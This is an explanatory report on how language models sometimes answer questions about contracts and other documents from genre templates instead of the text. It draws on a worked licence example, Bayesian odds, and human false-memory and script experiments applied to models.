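# When language models answer from the genre instead of the document

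## What a genre template is and how it can displace a document

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People give these models contracts, company policies and clinical notes and ask what the documents say. Sometimes the model answers with what documents of that kind usually say instead. For example, it may report a term found in most software licences when the licence it was given has a different term or doesn't address the point. Such an answer is hard to catch because it would be correct for most licences.

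The *source document* is the text that a user gives the model and asks about. A *genre template* is the wording, clauses and values that a kind of document usually contains, as a model has learned them from many examples. A *template override* is an error in which the answer follows the genre template where the source document contains something else or nothing on the point. Researchers have no settled term for this error, so this report uses a descriptive one. Few researchers have studied the error directly.

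Whether an answer is an error at all depends on what one checks it against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes this explicit by asking for a reference and a rule for conflicts. In one of its examples, a news article reports that a company missed analysts' revenue forecasts, and a model's summary has the company beating them. The rule makes the article the only authority, so no outside knowledge can rescue the summary. Questions about what a contract provides work the same way: the contract decides, however odd its terms. (Whether a court would enforce an odd term is a different question, and answering it takes law as well as the contract.)

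### One licence and four wrong answers

Suppose a company (the licensor) licenses its warehouse software to a customer (the licensee) for £100,000 a year. The licence caps the licensor's liability at three times the annual fees. The licensee may sublicense the software (pass on the right to use it) without the licensor's consent. The licensee must keep the licensor's information confidential, but may warn its own customers about security flaws. The licence has no clause allowing termination for convenience, which means ending the contract early without giving a reason.

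| Question | What the licence provides | Plausible wrong answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can the licensee recover if the software fails? | Up to three times the annual fees, £300,000 | Up to the last twelve months' fees, £100,000 | Substitution |
| May the licensee sublicense? | Yes, without consent | Only with the licensor's prior written consent | Substitution |
| May the licensee warn its customers about a security flaw? | Yes, under the exception | No, it must keep all the licensor's information confidential | Omission |
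| Can the licensee leave early without a reason? | No clause on the point | Yes, on thirty days' written notice | Insertion |

In a *substitution*, the model replaces the stated value or rule with a usual one. In an *omission*, it drops an unusual condition and keeps the ordinary rule around it. In an *insertion*, it reports a usual clause that the document lacks. Omissions are the hardest to judge because any summary leaves things out. An omission becomes an error when the missing condition would have changed the answer, as it does for a licensee that has just found a security flaw.

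A *default term* is a provision that is usual for its kind of document, and an *atypical term* is one that departs from the usual. What is usual depends on the sample of documents. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 16,140 signed agreements that started from the company's own free standard forms. Of the cloud service agreements, 96 percent cap liability at one times the fees, so a program could give that answer without reading the contract and be right in 24 cases out of 25.

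### Where the usual answer comes from

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Software cuts the prompt (here the licence and the question) into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From those tokens and the weights, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, usually one of the likeliest, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

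P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a model has written "The licensor's liability may not exceed" and could continue with either "three times the annual fees" or "the fees paid in the previous twelve months". The licence in the prompt raises the probability of the first phrase, and the many other licences in the training data raise the probability of the second. Early tokens matter a good deal because each later token depends on them. Once the model has written "the fees paid in the previous", almost nothing but "twelve months" fits.

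*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) describes training as hiding part of a sentence, having the model predict it, correcting the model, and repeating this over billions of sentences. For chat models, the hidden part is the next token. The knowledge that training leaves in the model's weights is called *parametric knowledge*, as opposed to what the model takes from the prompt. It includes facts about the world and also patterns, such as what tends to follow the heading "Limitation of Liability". The answer doesn't show which source produced it, so a liability cap typical of the genre reads as fluently as one copied from page nine of the document.

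Contracts suit this kind of learning unusually well because lawyers seldom draft them from scratch. Arbel and Hoffman describe parties drafting from old templates, and Common Paper's users keep a shared text and make their edits on a cover page. The same sentences therefore recur across thousands of agreements. The clauses within an agreement also predict each other, since the price reflects how the parties divided the risk, and that division reflects the terms on excuse and termination. A model can therefore predict one clause from the rest of the contract. The *genre prior* is narrower. It is the probability that a model gives to an answer based on the kind of document alone.

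An ideal reader would combine the genre prior with the text like this:

odds after reading = odds from the genre × how much likelier this text is under one answer than under the other

If the page has a legible clause with the words "three times the annual fees", the last factor is enormous and the prior stops mattering. If no passage on the point reaches the reader, the factor is one, and the genre prior is all that remains. A substitution on a visible clause therefore means that the text got far too little weight. Insertion is a little different. A missing clause is good evidence too, but only for a reader who has the whole document, and there is no sentence on the page to copy. (The formula is a standard for good reading. It does not describe the arithmetic inside a network.)

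### Errors that look the same

A wrong answer about the liability cap can have causes unrelated to the genre, and the cause is rarely clear from the answer alone.

The easiest error to distinguish from template override is an invented fact about the world. Suppose the model adds that a statute forbids caps above one year's fees, and no such statute exists. That claim has to be checked against the law, not the licence. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls this a factuality error and contrasts it with a faithfulness error, in which the output drifts from the input. Template override is a faithfulness error, though its content may be true of the world, since many licences do cap liability at a year's fees. The survey also distinguishes output that contradicts the source, as substitution does, from output that the source cannot verify, such as an insertion. Omission doesn't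 fit either category well, because a sentence that leaves out an exception may still be accurate in what it does state.

Retrieval failure is harder to spot. Many systems cut a long document into passages and show the model only a few of them. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives an example from CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts. One clause obliges a distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", and a definition elsewhere limits that word to the names in an exhibit. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not in the exhibit, GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly only when it was given the definition. In the paper's retrieval experiments on these contracts, only 29 to 44 percent of the passage sets included the relevant definition. Without it, the model falls back on the word's usual meaning, much as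 in an override, but the remedy is to retrieve the missing passage.

One test is to add the missing text and ask the question again. On 761 questions about an invented vocabulary, Wu and Xiao raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 70 to 97 percent correct by supplying the source's definition. Definitions that the model wrote from its own parametric knowledge raised it only to 71 percent, which shows that the improvement came from the source's content and not from the mere presence of a definition. On real contracts, adding definitions corrected 163 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Wu and Xiao suggest several reasons for the errors that remained, including faulty questions and definitions that refer to other parts of the contract. An error that remains after the text is added may come from template override, but it could also have one of these other causes.

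In a misreading, the model finds the right passage but parses it wrongly, for instance by attaching the confidentiality exception to the licensor. Misreadings should be more common in difficult sentences, whereas overrides, in which the genre's usual term replaces the document's, should occur mostly on atypical terms and produce the usual value. To tell the two apart, one can change "three times" to "one times" and then to "seven times" in an otherwise identical licence and compare the wrong answers. The values in those answers are better evidence than the error rate, because a strong expectation can also lead the model to the correct answer on a default term it has misread.

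A model may also mistake another number in the same document for the cap. If the licence requires £1 million of insurance, for example, the model may report that figure. A tester can check for this by changing the insurance figure and seeing whether the answer changes too. In the example licence, the tester should ask for the cap as a multiple of the annual fee rather than as an amount, because £100,000 is both the usual cap and the annual fee.

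Arbel and Hoffman ran into this problem with a supply contract for plastic bottles. They hid a clause in it that let the manufacturer bill the buyer for unwanted stock, either at current market prices or at material and storage cost. They then asked six models about it (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1). In 84 runs the models correctly answered that the buyer had to pay. Asked at what price, they chose the contract price from section 1 in 81 of those runs and the right answer in none. Arbel and Hoffman think the models favored the contract price because it was a conspicuous number. But the contract price is also a natural guess at what such a clause would contain, so the models could have given the same answer by relying on the genre.

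Repeating a question does little to show whether the model's answer is right. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 229 of Wu and Xiao's 761 questions incorrectly, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts.

Few researchers have made the comparisons needed to isolate an override. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) come closest in *LegalHalluLens*. They had four models (gemini-3-flash, gpt-5.2, qwen3-32b and llama-3.3-70b) extract clauses from the CUAD contracts with the full text in the prompt. Their category of fabricated clauses corresponds to insertion, and their "missing condition" label to omission. They also built a check for substitution, where a common value replaces the number in the text. They attribute the numeric errors to what the models learned about typical liability caps. That may well be right, but their labels don't record whether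 a wrong number is the usual one.

AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note, are a looser parallel. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, 47 percent of the staff who answered a survey reported fabricated content, including allergies, blood pressures and smoking status that nobody had discussed. Staff also said the notes tended towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks, includes notes that document examinations that never took place. Clinical notes normally contain these things, so it is reasonable to suspect that the scribe inserted them to fit the genre. Mishearing could also explain some of them, and we can't tell the two apart from staff reports.

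### Why the harm falls on negotiated terms

Strong expectations usually help a model, for example to make sense of a badly scanned page or recognise a liability cap under an unfamiliar heading. They also match the text most of the time, because a default is a term that most documents of that kind contain. Arbel and Hoffman compare this to human expertise, in which pattern matching helps with a typical deal but misleads when the parties have agreed to depart from the pattern. It misled lawyers in their experiment too. Most of the lawyers who misjudged the bottle contract assumed that the buyer owed money only for signed purchase orders, a sensible and common arrangement but not the one these parties had agreed on.

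The six models had similar trouble with a licence that closely resembles the example. Arbel and Hoffman hid one clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts, and all six models failed to predict the same five. One of the five let a licensee sublicense to any third party without the licensor's prior consent. Because the clause was hidden, the test measured what the models expected, not whether they would have overridden a clause they could read.

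Atypical terms get into a contract because somebody wanted them there. World Commerce & Contracting's *Most Negotiated Terms 2024* (2024) surveyed 937 organisations and found that limitation of liability was the most negotiated term and termination the fourth. That ranking shows where negotiators spend their effort, which is not quite the same as where the signed text departs from the form. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) has older figures on those departures. About half of the vendor forms with a liability cap set it at twelve months' fees, but only 39 percent of negotiated agreements did, and roughly 30 percent set it higher.

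The licensee in the example may have paid a higher fee to get its £300,000 cap. If a model reports £100,000, the licensee may settle a good claim for a third of what the contract allows. Yadav and Gurugubelli describe the opposite danger, in which a client relies for months on an invented cap. They also describe a non-compete clause that loses its "within 50 miles" qualifier. A reviewer has little reason to query a twelve-month cap, because it looks like every other one. The mistake will also barely lower an accuracy score averaged over all clauses, because most clauses are default terms, on which reciting the template scores as well as reading the contract.

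## Gist and false memory in people, and the same tests on language models

People make a similar mistake. After reading a short story about a visit to the doctor, they may remember the patient checking in with a receptionist whom the story never mentioned. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1930s, and since 2025 several groups have given language models the same tests. None of the tests uses contracts, so at best they measure something close to template override.

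### A word that was not on the list

In 1959 the psychologist James Deese read people lists of twelve words related to a thirteenth word that he left out. One list had thread, pin, eye, sewing and eight others, and some people wrote down "needle", the word he had left out, when they recalled the list. Roediger and McDermott revived the method in *Creating False Memories* (1995), and psychologists now call the missing word the critical lure.

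In their first experiment, 36 students heard six lists and wrote down what they remembered right after each one, with instructions not to guess. They wrote down the critical lure for 40 percent of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. They wrote down any other wrong word for only 14 percent of the lists, so they weren't guessing freely. They then took a recognition test, judging whether each word they saw had been on a list. They accepted 86 percent of the words they had heard, 84 percent of the critical lures and 2 percent of unrelated words.

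The second experiment used fifteen-word lists and 30 new students. False recall rose to 55 percent, compared with 47 percent recall for the real words in the middle of the lists. After half of the lists, the students did arithmetic instead of recalling the words. They later accepted 72 percent of the lures from those lists and 81 percent from the lists they had recalled, so recalling the words seems to have strengthened the error. Many also reported a vivid memory of hearing the lure.

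Some lists produce no false recall. Deese found a correlation of 0.87 between how often people falsely recalled a lure and how readily the words on its list brought it to mind in a separate association test. The list for "butterfly" used words that people associate with butterflies, but those words seldom bring "butterfly" to mind, and nobody falsely recalled it.

### Why people remember the missing word

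Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, one of the two main explanations. In their account, a person who hears a list stores two records in parallel. The *verbatim trace* holds the exact details, such as the word "doze" in a man's voice just after "blanket". The *gist trace* holds the meaning, in this case that the words had to do with sleep. Both traces support a "yes" to "doze", but only the gist trace supports a "yes" to the lure "sleep", which was not on the list. A person who recalls the actual words clearly can use them to reject the lure. A false memory arises when the person relies on the gist without checking it against those words.

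Verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces, so false memories should hold steady or increase while true ones decline. Campoy, Linde and colleagues (2026), in *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, tested this with 190 students, who saw lists of five words and took a memory test either immediately or after 3, 9 or 27 seconds of a distracting number task. With longer delays, the students recognised fewer of the real words and accepted more of the lures. The illusion appeared even with no delay, although the researchers had warned all the students about related words.

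The main rival to fuzzy-trace theory is the activation-monitoring account. Hearing "bed" and "tired" activates related words in memory, including "sleep". Later the person has to work out whether "sleep" feels familiar because somebody said it or because it came to mind, and sometimes gets this wrong. This account predicts Deese's correlation. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021) report in their review, *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, that the strength of association from the list words to the lure is still the best predictor of false recall. The account explains the effect of delay less well. If "sleep" and "doze" are both just active words, they should fade together. Campoy and colleagues preferred fuzzy-trace theory for that reason, though they don't regard the two accounts as mutually exclusive.

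In a third family of theories, global matching, a test word feels familiar in proportion to its total similarity to everything in memory, and a critical lure is a little like every word on its list. Because global matching needs neither gist nor associations, it explains why people also form false memories of nonsense words, which have no meaning to extract. Coane and colleagues conclude that no theory readily accounts for all the results. Global matching gets less attention than the other two families, but it fits one of the results on language models better than they do.

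### Stories with the usual parts filled in

Experiments with stories are a closer match for genre templates than experiments with word lists. Readers learn a genre template from other documents they read earlier, whereas the theme of a word list comes from the list itself.

The best-known experiments are Frederic Bartlett's, published in 1932. Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", several times. According to *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* (Alaoui-Soce and Tamir, 2026), the readers changed the order of events, added causal links they felt were missing and deleted elements that didn't fit their expectations. The additions look like insertions and the deletions like omissions. However, Bartlett published sample retellings without totals, and in 1995 Roediger and McDermott wrote that nobody had managed to replicate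 the repeated-retelling result. Alaoui-Soce and Tamir do cite replications. They also ran experiments in which people retold a story on five consecutive days. A story built like Cinderella changed less between retellings than an equally coherent story with an unfamiliar structure. This shows that a familiar structure makes memory more stable, but it doesn't show which details people got wrong.

Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, measured the additions directly. They used scripts, which are people's knowledge of how a routine activity usually goes. To check that people share this knowledge, they first asked 33 students to list the actions involved in eating at a restaurant. The students named 730 actions, and only four were named by just one student. Because people share scripts, they are a fair everyday counterpart to genre templates.

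They then gave 18 students 18 stories of about eight lines each. Every story included some actions from a script and left out others. Twenty minutes later the students wrote down each story as exactly as they could. On average, 19 percent of the actions they wrote down belonged to the script but were not in the story. If a student had also read a second story from the same script (for example, a visit to the dentist as well as one to the doctor), the figure was 31 percent, and with three such stories it was 28 percent.

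A recognition test with 45 other students gave the same picture. On a scale from 1 (sure I did not read it) to 7 (sure I did), they rated actions from the stories at 5.5, missing script actions at 3.9 and other false statements at 1.7. With three related stories, the rating for missing script actions rose to 4.8, while the rating for actual ones barely moved. Students might simply have confused the dentist with the doctor, but the ratings also rose for actions that appeared in none of the stories. (The researchers hadn't balanced their materials for that comparison, and they say so.)

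Bower and colleagues explain the error as the result of a sequence of checks. The reader first looks for the test sentence among the remembered sentences of the story. If it isn't there, the reader turns to the general script. If the action was recently active in the script, the reader accepts the sentence, because the story may well have included it and the reader may have forgotten it. This is reasonable for someone who knows that memory is patchy, but not for a reader who has the whole contract at hand.

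*Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities* (Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer, 1979) proposed a more compact kind of memory, called "pointer plus tag". The reader of a restaurant story stores one pointer to the whole restaurant script and a tag for each action that is atypical of it. Common Paper's forms, which have cover pages for changes, work in much the same way.

A pointer saves space but loses the information about which typical actions the story mentioned. Readers should therefore be unable to tell stated from unstated actions when the actions are very typical, and should do better with atypical ones. Two experiments confirmed both predictions. The more typical an unstated action was, the more often readers wrongly accepted it as part of the passage. Typicality did not predict how often they recognised actions that had been there. Readers therefore did better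 with atypical actions because they made fewer false alarms (wrong "yes" answers).

People do recall some unusual events better than routine ones. In the last experiment by Bower and colleagues, 24 students read six routine stories with small surprises and irrelevant remarks added. About ten minutes later they recalled 53 percent of the surprises, 38 percent of the routine actions and 32 percent of the irrelevant remarks. Among the surprises, they best recalled obstacles, such as a menu in a language the customer can't read (60 percent), and distractions, such as a waiter spilling soup (56 percent). They recalled 42 percent of mistakes, such as a waitress bringing a hot dog when the customer ordered a hamburger, which was not reliably better than for routine actions. The researchers describe such a mistake as an unexpected value in a standard slot, a description that also fits a liability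 cap of three times the annual fees.

### The word lists given to models

To give a language model the word-list test, researchers put the lists in the prompt and then ask whether particular words were on them. The lists stay in the prompt while the model answers, so the task is much easier for the model than for people.

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, 120 words from eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists. It recognised every word it had been shown, but it also accepted 11.4 percent of the critical lures, compared with 5.3 percent of other unstudied words. The researchers call this consistent with the human illusion. The effect is in the same direction as in people but far smaller. Each test had at most twelve lures, so 11.4 percent is about one word per test. Two smaller open-weight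 models (models that anyone can download and run) accepted no lures at all.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open-weight models from 2024 with 30 versions of the prompt. The three large ones were nearly immune. Two of the small ones accepted some lures and no control words, which is the human pattern in a weaker form. Qwen2 7B did badly on lures, but it did just as badly on unrelated words, so its errors had nothing to do with meaning. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, ran all 24 published lists on a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, and it accepted none of the lures.

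| Reader | Critical lures accepted | Other unstudied words accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 72–81% | 11% | Roediger and McDermott, second experiment |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% | Cao and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | 0% | – | Cao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B | 0–1.1% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
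| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | – | Barman and colleagues |

These lists are so well known in psychology that a model's training data probably includes them, along with the explanation that people falsely remember "sleep". The low rates may therefore partly reflect knowledge of the experiment. Barman and colleagues give a simpler reason, which I expect matters more. The model can compare the test word with the exact words in its prompt, while people relying on memory have no such record.

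Many systems search documents with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, applied such a model to the 24 lists. With the similarity threshold set just high enough to reject every unrelated word, the search still accepted 58.3 percent of the critical lures. That is close to the human false recall rate of 55 percent, but the match may be a coincidence, since a different embedding model in the later paper accepted only 20.8 percent. (The authors declare financial interests in a company, Dynamis Labs.) A search by meaning always returns something. If a contract has no termination-for-convenience clause, a search for one may return the clause on termination for breach, and the language model then has to detect the difference.

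### Familiar parts in new combinations

Models do much worse when the lure consists entirely of things in the prompt. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a set of 980 invented facts, each placing a made-up object in a made-up location. They then asked about those pairs and about 980 false ones that recombined the same objects and locations. They varied the number of facts each object and location appeared in, from one to twenty.

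The model went on recognising the true pairs, with a hit rate of 97.0 percent at one fact per item and 98.8 percent at twenty. Its false alarms on the recombined pairs rose from 16.9 to 52.5 percent. The researchers also computed a score from the probabilities that the model gave to its two possible answers:

evidence for "old" = log [P(old) / P(new)]

A positive score means the model favours "old", the answer that the pair was in the list. For false pairs, the average score rose from about −4.7 to about 0, where the model favours neither answer. For true pairs, it stayed well above zero and rose slightly. This fits global matching, in which a false pair made of much-used parts gains familiarity from each of the many stored facts it resembles. The rival account, in which each extra association weakens the link to any one fact, predicts weaker evidence for the true pairs.

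False alarms also rose during the test, from 12.7 percent in the first stretch of questions to 64.9 percent in the last. Each question and answer stayed in the prompt, so later questions came with a longer text and more mentions of the same items. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of position in the test. Questions from all levels of association appeared in random order throughout, so the order doesn't explain the rise from 16.9 to 52.5 percent across those levels.

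*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports a related error in 15 models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-14B. The models had to judge whether a letter matched the one a fixed number of places earlier. When that number was two, they wrongly answered "match" for a median 79 percent of letters that instead matched the letter in a neighbouring position, compared with 4 percent of other non-matching letters.

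Contracts contain a lot of material like this. For example, a contract may require the licensor to indemnify the licensee (cover its losses) against patent claims, and the licensee to indemnify the licensor against misuse of data. A model that reports that the licensee must cover patent claims has recombined parts that are all in the document. The result may look like a clause inserted from a genre template, but the model could have produced it from the document alone. The objects and locations in the experiment were made up, so the model had no usual answer to fall back on. A tester who counts every invented clause as an override will therefore count too many overrides.

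### Newer models, and what happens when notes replace the text

The word-list results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and there is only indirect evidence for newer ones. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included recalling digits, retelling stories and answering questions about a passage, but none used critical lures. With the material in the prompt, all the models scored nearly perfectly. Every model could repeat twenty digits, compared with an average of 6.9 for people.

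The researchers then had each model read the material, write at most four short notes and answer from the notes alone. The models' scores were now closer to people's on many of the tasks, though Claude Opus 4.6 came no closer on factual questions about a passage. The models still made different kinds of errors than people did. After getting one digit wrong, models working from notes also got the next one wrong 94 percent of the time, often because they ended the sequence early, compared with 71 percent for people.

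Such notes are roughly equivalent to memory without a verbatim trace, and real systems create them whenever they summarise a long document and answer from the summary. Wang and colleagues analysed errors in strings of digits, which have no typical content for a model to drift towards, so their results don't show whether such notes lose unusual clauses first.

### What carries over to contracts

According to fuzzy-trace theory, people remember the gist of a text longer than its exact words. A clause in a prompt doesn't fade before the model answers, so the theory can't explain why a model would replace a liability cap that is in its prompt. The theory fits better when the text is missing from the prompt because a search missed the passage or a summary left it out. But a model may also fail to use text that is in its prompt. In tests by Barman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B almost always found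 a fact in its prompt among fewer than 100 similar ones and almost never among more than 200. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and the limit for current models is surely much higher.

A gist also differs from a template. Someone who remembers only the gist of the example licence might say, vaguely but correctly, that the licensor accepted unusually high liability. In an override, the model would instead give a specific but false answer, a cap of twelve months' fees. The script experiments therefore match this error better than the word lists do, because the intruding material in them comes from knowledge of other cases.

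Those experiments give good reason to expect insertions. Readers who know a genre accept typical elements that the text lacks, and they do so more often when the element is more typical. If the same holds for models, they should invent common clauses, such as termination clauses, more often than rare ones. Deese's finding suggests that insertions should also depend on the rest of the contract, since some clauses are more strongly associated with the missing one than others. The doctor and dentist stories suggest that a model with several similar contracts in its prompt should insert more clauses into each. None of these experiments tested the predictions on contracts.

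Large models are nearly immune to word lures, which is evidence against a strong effect, but perhaps weaker evidence than it seems. The question "Was this word on the list?" prompts a model to check the wording, whereas it can answer "Can the licensee leave early?" from general knowledge without looking for a clause. A later section reports counts of invented clauses in real contracts, which are more direct evidence.

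The human results don't imply that atypical terms will be lost. If anything, people tend to remember unusual details, as the pointer-plus-tag experiments and the well-remembered obstacles show. But Bartlett's readers dropped what they couldn't fit into the story, and irrelevant remarks were remembered worst in the experiment by Bower and colleagues, so an odd detail with no apparent consequences may still be at risk. An exception for security flaws could look like such a detail until a flaw turns up. For an unusual number in an ordinary clause, the closest human result is the hot dog, at 42 percent against 38 for routine actions, a gap too small to support a prediction. The word-list tests can't show whether models lose atypical items, because every word on those lists fits the theme.

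## How strong the template is, measured on hidden contract clauses

Experiments on human memory suggest that a model will fill gaps with whatever is usual, but they can't show how strongly it expects a particular term in a contract. Counts of signed agreements show how common a term is. Researchers can also delete a clause and ask models to predict it, which shows how well the models know what is common and how well they predict when the parties chose something else. These tests measure the expectation that a clause has to overcome when a model can read it, but they can't catch a model contradicting that clause.

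### The odds on a liability cap

The earlier formula for an ideal reader is the odds form of Bayes' rule. In the usual terms it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after reading, the prior odds come from the genre, and the likelihood ratio comes from the clause. (The legal scholar Yair Listokin proposed in 2010 that courts interpret contracts this way.)

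In the agreements Common Paper counted, 96 percent of liability caps were set at one times the fees, so the odds against any other multiple are 24 to 1.

Suppose the only possible answers are "one times" and "another multiple", and a reader mistakes one for the other in 1 percent of clauses. When this reader sees another multiple, the likelihood ratio is 99 percent to 1 percent, or 99. The odds in favour of another multiple are then 99/24, about 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent. For a reader who misreads 10 percent of clauses, the ratio is only 9 and the odds are 9/24, a probability of 27 percent. This reader should answer "one times" even after seeing another multiple.

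Out of 1,000 agreements, 40 set the cap at an unusual multiple, and the careless reader reads 36 of them correctly. The same reader also misreads 96 of the 960 ordinary caps as unusual, so only 36 of the 132 apparent departures, or 27 percent, are real. At a misreading rate of 4 percent, half of the apparent departures would be real.

The careless reader would be right 96 percent of the time if it always answered "one times", and 90 percent of the time if it relied on its reading of the contract. An unreliable reader therefore does better on average by following the template, but all of its errors then affect parties with an unusual cap.

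Insertion works similarly. Common Paper found an automatic renewal clause in 87 percent of its cloud service agreements. Suppose a reader overlooks one such clause in ten and finds none in a particular contract. Out of 1,000 agreements, 130 lack the clause and the reader overlooks it in another 87, so the chance that it is absent is 130 in 217, or 60 percent. If the reader overlooks more than about 15 percent of these clauses, a contract in which they find none is still more likely than not to have one.

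This calculation models how expectation competes with the text, not how the network works. A real language model chooses among many possible answers and may not weigh the genre and the page as Bayes' rule would. The calculation does show how reliable a reader has to be before an unusual clause can outweigh the expectation set by the genre.

### Which contracts set the odds

The 96 percent is based on fewer than the 16,140 business-software agreements that Bauer (2026) cites in *The Institutional Window*. It covers only cloud service agreements, while the total in the original report also includes non-disclosure agreements and agreements with early test customers. Companies that pick Common Paper's free standard form are also probably content with standard terms. The report doesn't specify whether the 96 percent is a share of all the cloud agreements or only of the 99 percent that set the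 cap as a multiple of fees. Bauer assumes the latter, but the difference is too small to matter here.

For the example licence, whose cap is three times the fees, 24 to 1 is too low. Another 2.5 percent of the caps were half the fees, which leaves at most 1.5 percent above one times the fees. The odds against any higher cap are therefore at least 64 to 1. In Legal Evolution's sample of 289 negotiated agreements, all for low-risk technology deals under US law, the odds were only 1.3 to 1 (39 percent at twelve months' fees against roughly 30 percent higher).

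| Agreements counted | Prior odds against the unusual cap | Probability of the unusual cap after a reader with 1% errors sees it | The same with 10% errors | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Paper, any multiple other than one | 24 to 1 | 80% | 27% | 4% |
| Common Paper, any multiple above one | at least 64 to 1 | at most 61% | at most 12% | at most 1.5% |
| Legal Evolution, negotiated agreements with a higher cap | 1.3 to 1 | 99% | 87% | 43% |

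The same clause can be hard or easy to believe, depending on which contracts the reader has in mind and who drafted this one. For example, the twelve-month liability cap that vendors favour is atypical in customers' own forms. In Legal Evolution's data, fewer than 3 percent of those forms offered it, and almost 53 percent put no cap on the vendor's liability.

Usual contract terms also change, sometimes faster than developers retrain models. In 2024, fewer than 1 percent of Common Paper's cloud agreements prohibited the vendor from training AI on the customer's data. By 2026, 14 percent did. A model that learned from older contracts would be much too confident that a new agreement has no such ban.

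A model's prior depends on the contracts in its training data, which probably include many standard forms that companies publish online and few privately negotiated deals. The counts above don't measure that prior, so researchers have to query the model to find it.

### How a contract reveals its genre

A model also has to work out what kind of contract it is reading. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a theory that covers this step. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In their account, every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its parts follow one another. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it uses the same skill on a prompt:

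P(answer | prompt) = sum over all concepts of P(answer | prompt, concept) × P(concept | prompt)

They proved that a predictor of this kind can learn from examples in a prompt if its training text comes from a simplified statistical process. Small networks they trained on artificial text behaved much as the theory predicts. They didn't study contracts, and how well the account describes large commercial models is still debated.

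If the concept is the kind of contract, each line of the text is evidence about that kind as well as a statement of terms. "The licensor's liability may not exceed three times the annual fees" sets the cap, and it is also evidence that the document is a licence, probably a negotiated one. A line about notices or governing law doesn't change the cap, but it makes an ordinary software licence more probable, and such licences have ordinary caps. The example licence has only one clause that sets the cap and dozens of others that suggest what the cap would normally be.

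Recognising the genre doesn't force a model to override the document. The first factor in the sum still includes the whole prompt, so a good reader who knows the genre will still follow the clause on the cap. A good reader can also learn from departures from the standard form. For example, the right to sublicense without consent suggests that this licensee bargained well, which makes a high cap more plausible. If the clause on the cap is missing, the reader can rely only on the genre and hints like this one.

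### Three contracts with a clause removed

Arbel and Hoffman created that situation on purpose because they want to help courts supply terms that the parties never wrote down. For them, a good guess at a missing clause is a success. But the same ability can also mislead somebody who asks what a contract provides, because a model that guesses well can invent a very plausible clause.

They began with three contracts from US court files, which are behind a paywall and therefore less likely to be in training data. They deleted one clause from each contract and wrote a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

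One contract is between a rapper and a booking agency. The rapper cancels a show after a fall, and the deleted clause lets the agency keep its commission unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation. In another, an injured worker hires a law firm for a percentage of any recovery and settles with the employer a day later without telling the firm. The deleted clause makes the worker pay the full fee. The third is the bottle supply agreement from the first section.

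The human readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students and 48 lawyers and judges. The public chose the right answer 55 percent of the time, the students did slightly better, and the lawyers reached 59 percent. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant. The six models, each run twenty times, averaged 88 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question correctly, and GLM 5.1 scored lowest, at 70 percent. Arbel and Hoffman kept these models even as newer ones came out, to reduce the risk that a model had read about the study, so the scores describe the systems of early 2026.

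A follow-up question was about a detail of the deleted clause, such as what would make the agency lose its commission. About 26 percent of the human readers answered both questions correctly, compared with 54 percent of the model runs. The models did well on the details of the agency and law-firm contracts but failed completely on the bottle price.

The averages don't show how much scores differed between contracts. Only 32 percent of the public got the rapper's contract right, even though another section reads "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission," while the leading models scored above 90 percent. On the bottle contract, the models did no better than the public or the students. A high score can therefore come from finding a related sentence elsewhere in the document as well as from knowing the genre, and a test that only hides a clause can't distinguish the two.

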